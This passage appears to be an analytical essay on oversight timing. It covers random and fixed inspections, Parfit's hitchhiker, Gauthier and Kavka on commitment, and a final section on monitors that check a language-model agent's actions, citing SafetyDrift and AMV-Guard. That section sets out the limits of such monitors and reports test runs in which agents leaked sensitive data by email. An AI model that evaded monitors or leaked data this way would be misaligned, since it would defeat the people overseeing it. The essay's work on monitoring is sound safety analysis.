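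A 28% chance of being caught may still deter an agent, but by the condition in the first section, the penalty has to be at least 3.5 times the agent's gain. An agent who commits one ten-day breach after another for a month runs a 63% risk of being caught at least once. Under fixed dates, no penalty deters a breach that leaves no trace, because the agent never incurs it. If the breach does leave a trace, inspectors will find it at the next visit. That is too late to prevent the breach, but the agent can still be punished, so knowing the date benefits the agent much less.

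### Surprise visits that follow a pattern

The 28% figure holds only if the agent cannot use past visits to predict the next one. Statisticians call such a schedule memoryless. The gaps between visits follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) includes a method for building a practical rota with this property. The method assigns five inspectors so that each site gets a visit every five days on average, and it rejects any rota whose gaps fail a statistical test for the exponential distribution.

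Many schedules that look random fail this requirement. Suppose the overseer visits once in each thirty-day month, on a day she picks at random. An agent visited on the 8th knows that she will not return that month. If the visit falls on or before the 20th, as it does in two months out of three on average, he has at least ten safe days, enough for the whole breach.

US nursing homes appear to take advantage of a similar pattern. Their inspections are usually unannounced but often follow a predictable schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduce their effort after a visit, when another is unlikely to come soon, and increase it as the next one approaches. Residents' survival rises and falls with that effort. This suggests a more serious problem than the hospital study does, because residents spend much longer in the slack period after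 a visit than hospital patients spend in an inspection week.

*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes an experiment on the illegal sale of hake, a fish. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one, at high or low frequency, while mystery shoppers tried to buy the fish. Vendors hid their hake about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. They also seem to have learned over time. In the markets with predictable visits, the share who froze their fish, presumably to pass it off as legal stock, rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

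This result seems to conflict with the air monitor findings, where more frequent sampling on published dates was associated with less gaming. One likely reason for the difference is how long the evasion has to last. A county that wants a clean sample has to keep pollution down for a whole day, so doubling the number of sampling days doubles the effort of gaming. A fish vendor needs to hide his stock only while the inspector is at the stall, and each extra visit helps him predict when she will come. More visits on a known schedule therefore help when the inspected party has to comply for a while in order to look compliant.

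### When fixed dates are better

The ten-day example shows that fixed dates can make sense when the overseer can keep the time between visits shorter than the time a breach takes. Economists have found other cases for fixed dates in models where the agent's conduct changes gradually.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. Customers cannot see the quality, so they pay according to the firm's reputation, which is the probability they assign to its quality being high. An inspection costs the overseer money and makes the quality public. There are no fines, so the firm cares about inspections only because they affect its reputation. The overseer wants the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the firm making an effort.

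Let T be the time until the next inspection, r the rate at which the firm discounts the future, λ the rate at which quality responds to effort, and k the cost of effort. The firm keeps trying if and only if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ k(r+λ)/λ.

The left side measures how strongly the next inspection motivates the firm today. It is smaller when the inspection is further away, because the firm is impatient and because the quality it builds now may not last until then.

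With the invented values r = 0.1, λ = 0.9 and k = 0.45, and time in years, the right side is 0.5. Random inspections then have to come once a year on average, and fixed ones every 8.3 months, which is 44% more often. The firm is least motivated just after a fixed inspection, when the next is furthest off, so the interval has to be short enough to motivate it even then. Later in the cycle the firm has more reason to try than it needs, and the excess is of no use to the overseer. Random inspections keep the firm's motivation constant at exactly the required level.

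But a purely random schedule sometimes sends an inspector back a week after her last visit, when she will learn almost nothing. This matters if the overseer also wants the information for its own sake, for example to steer pupils away from a bad school. Varas and colleagues proved that the best schedule then begins with a "holiday", a fixed period after each inspection in which nobody comes. When it ends, the overseer either inspects for certain or inspects with some probability, and if she doesn't, she comes at a constant random rate from then on. The length of the holiday may depend on the last result. In the example, the possibilities look like this:

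| Holiday after each inspection | Chance of an inspection when it ends | Average inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 28% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 65% | 1.17 |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 1.44 |

A three-month holiday after each inspection rules out the least informative visits and requires only 4% more inspections than a purely random schedule. An overseer of many firms can do this by keeping two lists, one of recently inspected firms that she leaves alone and one of firms that she picks from at random.

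The best schedule is closer to fixed dates when the overseer values the information more and the firm needs less pressure to comply. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, for which American rules require certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Airlines already have strong reasons to avoid crashes, so the checks are mainly for finding faults. Restaurants are at the other extreme, because a kitchen can clean up for an announced visit and go back to its habits the next day.

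The advantage of random dates in this model depends on the inspection showing the firm's condition on the day of the visit. Some inspections instead show whether the agent has broken the rules at any time since the last one, as an audit of complete accounts might, so he cannot hide a violation by correcting it just before the visit. If his conduct also has no effect on how long his job lasts, fixed and random dates that motivate him equally well cost the overseer the same.

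Fixed review dates are cheaper than random ones if good work brings the job to an end. Suppose a researcher receives a salary of 1 a year until he makes a discovery. Discoveries arrive at a rate of 0.9 a year if he works and never if he idles. He discounts the future at 10% a year, and a review that finds he has idled ends his funding. Working is worth 1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1 to him. Idling until a fixed review after τ years is worth (1 − e^(−0.1τ))/0.1, which is no more than 1 as long as τ is at most 1.05. To deter idling, random reviews would have to come 0.9 times a year, or about every 1.1 years, which is a similar frequency. But a researcher who works has a 61% chance of making his discovery before the first fixed review, in which case the funder never has to hold it, while one who idles will always still be funded when the date comes. If the researcher works, the funder pays on average for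 0.63 fixed reviews before the discovery, compared with one random review.

The opposite holds for a job that consists of preventing disasters. If a night guard sleeps, a fire may destroy the building and end his job long before a distant inspection, so that inspection does little to deter him. Only an inspection that might come soon does. A fixed schedule rules out an early inspection for a long period after each visit, while under a random schedule one might always come soon. If sleeping makes fires sufficiently likely, random dates are best even when inspectors sometimes miss the evidence. When they can miss it, the best schedule again starts with a holiday from inspections, because an inspector who found nothing last week will probably find nothing this week either.

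These results assume that the overseer keeps to her schedule. Inspections are costly, so she may be tempted to skip one once an agent is behaving well. Everyone can see when she misses a fixed date, but nobody can tell when she skips a random visit unless she oversees many agents and has promised to inspect a certain share of them. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a case in which the agent can also report its own breaches, and finds that regular inspections produce the greatest compliance. The overseer suspends inspections while a reported breach continues, since she already knows what she would find.

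Sometimes an overseer should tell the agent that inspections have become more likely. Suppose drivers will obey the speed limit if the chance of being caught is at least 20%, but the police have only enough officers to make it 10% every day. Spreading the officers evenly deters nobody. If the police instead concentrate them on half the days and tell drivers which days, everyone obeys the limit on those days. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that random bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for several police objectives, and found support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

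Some overseers can design the test as well as choose its timing. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, found that an employer who must keep a worker trying should look for rare but telling signs of shirking, which arrive at random times, and dismiss the worker at the first one. The signs should become rarer and more reliable the longer the worker has been in the job, because he has more to lose.

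### Information that arrives before the work is finished

An inspection during the work can allow remedies that are no longer available once the work is done. *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information* (Khalil, Lawarree and Scott, 2013) analyzes this for an agent who knows how hard a job is and may exaggerate, because passing off an easy job as a hard one earns a hard job's pay for less effort. The overseer privately receives a signal of the job's difficulty that is sometimes wrong.

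If the hint comes after the job, all she can do is cut the agent's pay. But nobody else can verify the hint, and she would profit from inventing one. To be credible, she has to give up the penalty, for instance to charity. Mistakes then become expensive, because agents who are honest about a hard job will sometimes lose money too, and they accept the contract only if the pay makes up for it. Let a be the probability that the hint is right and s the probability that the job really is hard. A penalty of 1 reduces what she must pay to keep the other agents honest by 2a − 1, which matters with probability 1 − s, and it wastes 1 with probability s(1 − a). The hint is therefore worth using only if

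a > 1/(2 − s).

It has to be right more than 67% of the time if half the jobs are hard, and more than 91% if nine in ten are, because in that case almost everyone she might accuse is honest.

If the overseer gets the hint before the agent starts, she can make the job smaller. She loses some of the output by doing this, so she has no reason to make a false accusation. The smaller job also hurts a liar more than an honest agent, because the liar was going to profit from every unit. Khalil and colleagues found that an early hint is useful even if it is very inaccurate, and that the overseer may be willing to pay extra to get it early. The advantage depends on her making the observation herself. If she relies on an outside auditor whom the agent can bribe, shrinking the job does nothing to prevent the bribe, because the auditor cares only about money.

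An overseer who wants to use such remedies does better to time her visits by the progress of the work than by the calendar. If each job takes ten days, visits at random times, averaging one every thirty days, would miss 72% of jobs, while a check at the halfway stage of each job would reach every one. But she usually depends on the agent to tell her when the work has reached that stage. Leighton often failed to give this notice at Hung Hom, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that reviews supposed to be triggered by a change at an AI developer depend on the developer in the same way.

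## Promises that must be judged before they fall due

An overseer can usefully inspect a job halfway through because she can still change the remaining work. A promise to pay later for help received now has no halfway stage, because the helper gives all the help before the other person keeps or breaks the promise. The helper can therefore examine only the other person's disposition, meaning how he is inclined to act when payment is due.

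The best-known example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert, and he stops the only other driver nearby, a stranger. He can't reward her now, but he promises to pay her a large sum once she has driven him home. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there. Philosophers call the case Parfit's hitchhiker, and in later versions the destination is often the nearest town, where he could withdraw the money. The man is the agent, his promise is the constraint, and the driver is the overseer.

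### What the driver can learn in time

A driver who cares only about money should rescue the man if

P(he pays | what she can read now) × payment > cost of the rescue.

Suppose the payment is $1,000 and the rescue costs her $200 in fuel and lost time. She should then stop for anyone whose chance of paying is above 20%. If only one stranded man in ten would pay, and she can't tell which, a rescue brings in $100 on average, so she should drive past them all.

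Now suppose she talks to each man through the car window and correctly judges four in five of those who would pay and four in five of those who wouldn't. Of every hundred men, 26 would seem honest to her, of whom eight would pay and eighteen would cheat. A man who seems honest therefore has an 8 in 26, or 31%, chance of paying, which makes rescuing him worth $308 on average, more than it costs. A man who seems dishonest has a less than 3% chance of paying. If she rescues the 26 and leaves the other 74, she collects $8,000 and spends $5,200, so the value of information from the conversation is $28 a man, compared with $80 for perfect judgement.

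Seeing whether the stranded man pays would be far better evidence, but the driver can't use it to decide whether to rescue him, because he can pay only after the rescue. The IRS could hold a refund until the wage records arrived, and an engineer can delay a concrete pour until someone has checked the steel, but the driver can't delay the rescue until the man pays. She may learn something about the next stranded man from whether this one pays.

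A trustworthy man wants her to read him well. If he is the kind who pays, she rescues him four times in five, and each time he ends up $1,000 poorer. If he is the kind who cheats, she rescues him one time in five and he keeps his money. Let V be what a rescue is worth to him. Being trustworthy is better for him if

0.8 × (V − 1,000) > 0.2 × V,

which is true when V is above about $1,333. Most people facing death in a desert would put it a good deal higher.

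Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide on the spot to pay, even though the decision would save him. Nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, and the man knows that he never acts against his own interests and that paying will be against them. If he does decide to pay, he must believe that he is no longer that kind of person, and the driver will trust him only if he is right about this.

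### Keeping agreements with people who keep theirs

In the desert only the driver has to trust someone, but in many agreements both sides do. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) describes a game in which two players each show a coin. Each gets $2 if both show heads and $1 if both show tails. If they differ, the one who showed tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. Tails is the better choice whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximise their own winnings get $1 apiece when they could have had $2. They could promise each other to show heads, but neither would have a reason to keep the promise.

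Gauthier's solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) was to become a different kind of chooser. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself at the moment of acting. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with people she expects to keep it too, and maximises her own payoff the rest of the time. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the book's main argument is that acquiring the disposition to constrained maximisation is rational because it gives one the highest payoff available in practice from dealing with others who share it.

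How well this works depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions. If everyone's disposition were transparent, constrained maximisers would cooperate only among themselves and lose nothing to cheats. If dispositions were hidden, a constrained maximiser could not identify others like her. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but still make mistakes.

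We can work out how much they need to see. Let the payoffs be 1 for exploiting somebody who keeps the agreement, u″ for cooperating, u′ for making no deal and 0 for keeping the agreement with a cheat, where u″ is larger than u′. Let

- p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate;
- q be the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a cheat for one of her own kind, so that he exploits her;
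- r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

A straightforward maximiser gets u′ unless he meets a constrained maximiser and takes her in, which raises his payoff to 1. On average he gets

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

A constrained maximiser also starts from u′. She gains u″ − u′ when she meets another of her kind and they recognise each other, and she loses u′ when a cheat takes her in. On average she gets

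u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

Her average is higher if rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The ratio p/q measures how much more often a constrained maximiser cooperates successfully with another constrained maximiser than she is deceived by a cheat. It must be large when cheating brings a much greater benefit than cooperating, and larger still when cheats are common.

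With u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3, the right side is 2 + (1 − r)/r, or (r + 1)/r. So p/q must be above 3 if half the population are constrained maximisers, and above 11 if only one person in ten is. If half are, and p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, a constrained maximiser does better than a straightforward one, averaging 0.417 against 0.367. The threshold never falls below 2, however many constrained maximisers there are. People who guessed at random could not reach it, because a straightforward maximiser would fool them at least as often as two of them recognised each other.

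In terms of accuracy the requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose everyone judges other people's dispositions correctly with the same probability s, independently of one another, and a deal goes ahead only if both sides want it. Two constrained maximisers then both have to judge correctly, so p is s², while a cheat needs only one mistake, so q is 1 − s. With the payoffs above:

| How often people judge correctly | p/q | Share of constrained maximisers above which constraint pays |
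|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.6 | It never pays |
| 75% | 2.3 | 80% |
| 80% | 3.2 | 45% |
| 90% | 8.1 | 14% |
| 95% | 18 | 6% |

Whether constraint is the better policy also depends on the payoffs. If we rescale the coin game so that its best result is 1 and its worst is 0, cooperating is worth 5/6 and making no deal is worth 2/3. At 80% accuracy, constraint is then better only if more than 77% of people are constrained, because a player who trusts a cheat loses so much.

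Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model by examining what values the measures of translucency can take and by allowing for accidental exploitation. This could happen when two constrained maximisers must act simultaneously and only one recognises the other. She cooperates, but he takes her for a cheat and does not. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the pair average 1/2, more than the 1/3 they would get without a deal, so such accidents do constrained maximisers no harm on average. In the coin game, however, one would win $3 and the other lose $3, for an average of nothing, which is worse than getting $1 each.

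Franssen also raised a more damaging objection, that the argument may apply only to one person joining a population that follows fixed rules and doesn't choose rationally. The derivation does treat r as given. But if everybody is deciding whether to become a constrained maximiser, r depends on what they all decide. At 80% accuracy and with the payoffs in the table, constraint is better for each person if more than 45% choose it and worse if fewer do. A whole population could therefore settle on constraint or on its absence, and the inequality gives no reason to expect the better outcome. This is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to base morality on strategic choice, in which each person responds to the choices of others, and thought that choice in a fixed environment could not support it.

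### Reading an intention in place of an act

If a disposition is hard to see, an overseer might hope for an instrument that could detect it. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a brain scanner that can detect intentions. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If the scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind and not drink.

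Most people would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but drinking the toxin doesn't earn the money. By the afternoon, you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this already, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow doesn't work, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Hiring a hitman to kill you if you fail to drink would give you a reason to drink, but the contract forbids such arrangements. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention.

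Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under our control. He regarded them as dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and here there are reasons to have the intention but none to drink. An overseer who rewards an agent for intending to comply therefore has the same problem as the billionaire. The reward makes the agent want the intention, but he needs a reason to comply before he can form it. The scanner can detect people who already have such a reason, perhaps because they take pride in carrying out all their plans, but the prize does not give anyone else that reason.

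The billionaire pays for the intention to drink and does not care whether anybody does, while the driver cares only whether the man pays. A scanner in her car would detect a man who planned to change his mind in town, because he would not really intend to pay, but it would miss one who intended to pay and later changed his mind unexpectedly. If only 15% of the men who sincerely intended to pay at the roadside still paid in town, she could expect an average of $150 from a man who passed a perfectly accurate scan, and she should leave him there.

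It is unclear what the scanner should look for. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, pointed out that the puzzle raises difficult questions about what intending is, although most commentators had asked when an intention is rational. If an intention is a disposition, as Kavka thought, it may show up only in how the man would behave under various conditions. A picture of his brain at midnight is then useful only if researchers already know which brain states go with which later behaviour, and learning that takes many observations of people who did or did not follow through.

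### Why pay after the rescue?

Suppose the driver trusts the man and takes him to town. Once he is at a cash machine, the rescue can't be undone and he will never see her again. Paying her $1,000 would gain him nothing, so it looks irrational, even though being the kind of person who pays has just saved his life.

In 1967 Gauthier saw no way around this. He wrote that considerations of advantage could not by themselves justify accepting a real disadvantage, but by 1983 he had decided he was wrong. As Darwall (1986) describes it in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Gauthier reasoned that a person does better by accepting a theory on which he should keep such agreements than one on which he should always maximise. He inferred that the first theory is correct as well as useful to believe. If it is correct, the man at the cash machine acts rationally when he pays.

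Parfit rejected this inference. Suppose the self-interest theory of rationality implies that a person should make himself believe it is rational to keep costly promises. If the theory is true, this belief is false, because the theory implies that keeping a costly promise is irrational. If the theory is false, it can't support the belief. Either way, the belief's usefulness doesn't show that it is true.

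Parfit also gave an example in which the inference leads to disaster. You and I live on an island, and neither of us can deceive the other. You have made yourself into someone who always carries out his threats, and you force me to work for you by threatening to blow up the island. I escape by making myself into someone who always ignores threats and believes that this is rational. This is sensible, because you now have no reason to threaten me. But one day you forget that I have changed, and you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you my coconut. I refuse, and you carry out the threat. Parfit thought it plainly irrational to die over a coconut, although acquiring the disposition that led to it had been rational. He called such conduct "rational irrationality".

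A defender of Gauthier could reply that the man in the desert has already been saved when he pays, so his disposition has done what he acquired it for, whereas the islander's has failed. That difference is real, but the islander's disposition was a good bet too, and we judge his refusal irrational because of what he knows when he refuses. When the man from the desert reaches the cash machine, he knows just as well that paying will gain him nothing. He may still have some other reason to pay, such as gratitude or the wrongness of cheating his rescuer, and Parfit allowed for that.

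The driver only needs the man to pay, whether or not paying is rational, but the dispute about its rationality affects what she should look for. If Parfit is right, a selfish man who thinks clearly will see no reason to pay once he is in town, so his clear thinking is a bad sign. She should prefer someone whose honesty is a habit or a moral conviction that he will not reconsider at the cash machine. If Gauthier is right, a selfish man who has thought the matter through might also pay.

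### Signs that people can fake

A selfish man does better to appear trustworthy than to be trustworthy. Parfit notes that such a man would often keep his promises to keep up the appearance, but break them when he could do so secretly. Parfit avoided this problem by assuming that nobody can lie convincingly. He thought that many people can't, and that more people would likely be unable to if someone invented cheap and accurate lie detectors.

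Faking can also harm honest people. In the example with the driver, one cheat in five seems honest. As cheats improve, the chance that an honest-looking man will pay falls. Once more than 36% of cheats can pass as honest, that chance drops below 20%, and the driver should drive past everyone. The men who would have paid are then left in the desert too, even though they act and look the same as before.

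In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt help people keep commitments that their narrow interests would lead them to break. A man who would feel terrible about cheating the driver has a reason to pay even when nobody could make him. Emotions also show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to control, so faking might be hard and others can recognise such a man in advance. The blush in Parfit's story would be evidence of this sort. Frank and two colleagues later let strangers talk before playing a one-off game like the one with the coins, and found that the strangers could predict better than chance who would cheat.

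Frank's theory also offers an answer to the objection that paying is irrational. If the guilt would be worse for the man than losing $1,000, paying is in his interest, and he is no longer the man Parfit described. But this works only for people whose guilt is strong enough. Predicting better than chance is also a weak standard, since in the table above people who are right 70% of the time do better by cheating. A driver reading a face at midnight may be misled, because an honest man who is frightened and cold may tremble and stammer, and a cheat who feels no guilt has none to detect. Frank did not expect cheats to disappear, because when cheats are rare people stop bothering to scrutinise one another, and cheating becomes profitable again.

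Even a sign nobody can fake shows only what the man is like now. Suppose one man in ten is sincere at the roadside, the driver can recognise sincerity with the same 80% accuracy as before, and insincere men never pay. Rescuing a man who seems sincere is then worthwhile only if at least 65% of sincere men still pay when they reach town. Fear may make a man entirely sincere in the desert, but it will be gone by the time he has to pay. The driver can reduce this risk by looking for lasting traits, which usually means asking about the man's life before tonight.

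### Records, contracts and security

If the man has a reputation, the driver can use evidence from before the rescue. She might know from mutual friends that he has always paid his debts. She is then checking his earlier promises, where there was conduct to observe. He also has a reason to pay if she can tell those friends afterwards that he cheated her. But in a long series of dealings, a straightforward maximiser may build as good a record as a constrained one until the last round, because cheating earlier would lose him future business. The two behave differently only when no more business will follow, as with a promise to a stranger in a desert. The best evidence would be promises he kept when he thought nobody would find out, but other people seldom hear about those.

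A binding contract changes what the driver has to find out. If a court would make him pay the $1,000 and a penalty on top, he has a reason to pay whatever his character. She then needs to know whether the contract is enforceable, where he lives and whether he has any money, all of which she could in principle check before setting off. Whether he pays is checked afterwards, and the prospect of that check deters him from defaulting. Kavka had to forbid such arrangements because they would have made his puzzle trivial. Someone who has hired a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink the toxin has an excellent reason to drink it and can easily intend to.

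In the desert, with no lawyer and perhaps no phone signal, the driver may have to settle for collateral. Suppose the man gives her a watch that she could sell for $300, to be returned when he pays. If the watch is worth no more than $300 to him, he would rather lose it than pay $1,000, so it won't make him keep his promise. But she has it before they leave, and it covers the $200 cost of the rescue with $100 to spare, so she can drive him to town without judging his character.

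## Software agents about to take an action that cannot be undone

An overseer of software can make every action wait for a check, unlike the driver in the desert, who can only be paid after the rescue. The agent here is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, then receives the result and chooses the next action. The overseer can place a second program, called a monitor, between the model and its tools. The monitor checks each action before it happens and can allow or block it.

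Having a person check every action would be slow. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, timed five debugging runs by a small model and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. If a person needed thirty seconds to approve each one, the work would take about twenty times as long. A reviewer who has just approved two hundred harmless actions is also unlikely to read the next one carefully. The overseer therefore has to decide which actions to check, and which of those checks the monitor can do without a person.

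### Which constraints a monitor can enforce

Suppose a company wants its agent never to send a certain confidential file outside. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a simple monitor for a rule of this type, which forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has read the file. It allows everything until then and blocks every message afterwards, without needing a forecast. Because it stops a message before it leaves, the detection delay and the response time are close to zero, and the last useful moment for the check is the moment of sending.

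Schneider worked out what such a monitor can enforce if it knows only the steps so far and the one the agent is about to take, and can only stop the agent. The constraint has to meet two requirements:

- Any breach must be visible from a finite number of steps. The monitor cannot overlook a bad sequence because a later step might put it right, since the agent may stop before taking that step.
- The monitor must be able to block the step that completes the breach.

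The constraint "delete the customer's data eventually" fails the first requirement because the agent might still delete the data later, so no record of its steps can prove a breach. A deadline of thirty days makes a breach provable, but the constraint then fails the second requirement. The end of the thirtieth day completes the breach, and a monitor can't prevent that by stopping the agent, since a stopped agent won't delete anything. Schneider noted that limits counted in steps are different, because a stopped agent takes no more steps. A monitor could therefore enforce "delete the data within a thousand steps" by halting the agent at the thousandth step, which would technically satisfy the constraint even though the data had not been deleted.

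*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this difference into the theory by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a failed login or the passing of a minute. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, by refusing any login in that time, but it cannot enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within three minutes, because it cannot stop time from passing.

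A monitor that can take actions as well as block them can enforce more constraints. European data protection law normally gives a company at most a month to erase a person's data on request. *Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023) presents a monitor for web applications that can delete the data itself, either at once or on a chosen day before the deadline. In tests, the applications still answered ordinary requests within 75 milliseconds. The monitor can delete data only where it controls the database, so if the company has already shared the data with another firm, the monitor can notify that firm but cannot delete its copy.

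Even the rule about the confidential file is hard to enforce. The monitor has to recognise every way of sending something, and Schneider warned that some of these may lie deep inside the system. The rule also forbids messages the company wouldn't mind, such as one telling a colleague that the agent has finished. The company only wants to keep the file's contents inside, but whether a message reveals them depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. A single run doesn't show that, so the monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages.

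### Predicting a breach several steps ahead

A less drastic monitor might intervene only when a breach is likely. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to estimate that likelihood several steps before a breach.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk states: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Reading sensitive data is enough to put a run in the mild state, and reading passwords or similar credentials puts it in the elevated state. A run becomes critical if the agent has accessed sensitive data and also uses a network tool. If the network action is also irreversible, like an email to an outsider, the run enters the violated state and stays there.

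Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks. They used 285 of these runs to estimate the chance of moving from each state to every other in a single step, then used those estimates to calculate the risk over several steps. In the critical state, for example, the chance of a breach at the next step was about 7%, so the chance within five steps is 1 − 0.93⁵, or roughly 30%. They define a point of no return as a state with a more than 85% chance of a breach within five steps.

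| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a breach | Chance of a breach within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from any state |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from any state |

By this definition, of the two task types, only communication tasks have points of no return. The monitor uses separate estimates for each type and raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which contained a breach, and compared it with a list of suspicious tools and with a second language model acting as judge.

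| Monitor | Breaches detected | False alarms among harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| List of suspicious tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same, with the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's alarms came 3.7 steps before the breach on average.

Most of SafetyDrift's performance may come from knowing the type of task, which the other monitors apparently did not use. A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run, and never during a technical one, would catch 180 of the 186 breaches (97%) across all 357 runs and give false alarms on 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). The test runs have about the same proportions, so there the rule would catch about 36 of the 38 breaches and wrongly flag about four of the 34 harmless runs, which matches SafetyDrift's results.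 Following the agent's steps therefore seems to have added little or nothing to detection, though it does delay the alarm until a run reaches a risky state.

Some of the runs labelled as breaches may have been harmless. The labels record that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained, so an agent that removed the personal details first still counts as having leaked them. This might help explain why every communication run was labelled a breach. If nine of the 36 runs that the monitor caught were harmless in this way, its detection rate would hardly change, at 27 out of 29, but its false alarm rate would rise from 12% to 30%, or 13 out of 43.

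Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a breach. This follows from their model, in which every state has some chance of leading to a worse one, no state leads back, and no state represents a finished task. A run that never ends must therefore reach a breach eventually, even if the chance per step is one in a million. Real tasks end, and nearly half of the 357 runs ended without a breach. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the relevant figure is the chance of a breach within the expected length of the task.

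Their point of no return also isn't one in the sense used so far, because an agent in the mild state hasn't sent the email yet and the monitor can still block it. If blocking is the response, the point of no return is when the email is sent, and the 85% figure is a forecast of reaching it.

The forecast may not be needed in this study. A breach is defined as a step that takes the run into the violated state, and the monitor works out the new state before the action happens. The monitor could therefore let the agent carry on until it attempts such a step, then block only that step. By the study's own labels, this would prevent nearly every breach with hardly any false alarms, without using probabilities.

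An early warning is more useful than a last-moment block if the response takes time or if stopping sooner prevents wasted work. But at the pace Modgil measured for his debugging agent, 3.7 steps last about six seconds, which is too short for a person to read the run and make a decision. The monitor would have to pause the agent while the person did so, and it could also do that just before the email goes out.

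The test had only 72 runs, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms. The main results all come from one model. Another 19 runs with a smaller Anthropic model gave similar results, but they are too few to be strong evidence. More than half of the test runs contained a breach, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If only one run in a hundred led to a breach, about one in thirteen alarms from a monitor with these error rates would be correct.

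### Checking a memory only when the result could change the action

Some actions are dangerous only if the agent is wrong about a fact, and quickly checking that fact may be enough to make them safe. For such cases, Wang and colleagues (whose results on stakes and checking appear in the first section) built AMV-Guard, a gate for agents that act on facts they stored in earlier sessions, such as a customer's address from sixty days ago. The gate identifies the stored facts that a proposed action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and decides whether to check any of them.

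Let R be the expected loss from going ahead and κ the loss from declining. The gate allows the action only if R is no larger than κ and no larger than a fixed limit, and if the chance of serious harm is also below a limit. If the gate stops checking now, the expected loss is therefore

V = R if the action passes these tests, and V = κ if it does not.

A further check is worthwhile if its value of information, the expected fall in V, exceeds its cost. The gate runs the check whose value exceeds its cost by the most, then updates its estimates and repeats the calculation. When no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a first check that would be worthwhile if a second could follow. If it finds none, it allows or declines the action. If a check shows that a necessary fact is false, the gate sends the agent back to make a new plan.

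The gate may therefore let the agent send printed documents to a stored address without checking it, but require confirmation of the same address before the agent sends a laptop.

Wang and colleagues tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools such as contacts and messaging. They let an agent store facts, secretly changed the simulated world in most types of case, and then gave the gate the first consequential action the agent proposed. They ran each of the 640 test cases three times.

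| Policy | Average cost of checks | First actions that were harmful and went ahead | Harm from any cause | Cases in which the agent acted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0 | 66.7% | 68.8% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 1.98 | 23.7% | 28.0% | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 7.0% | 44.2% | 73.9% |

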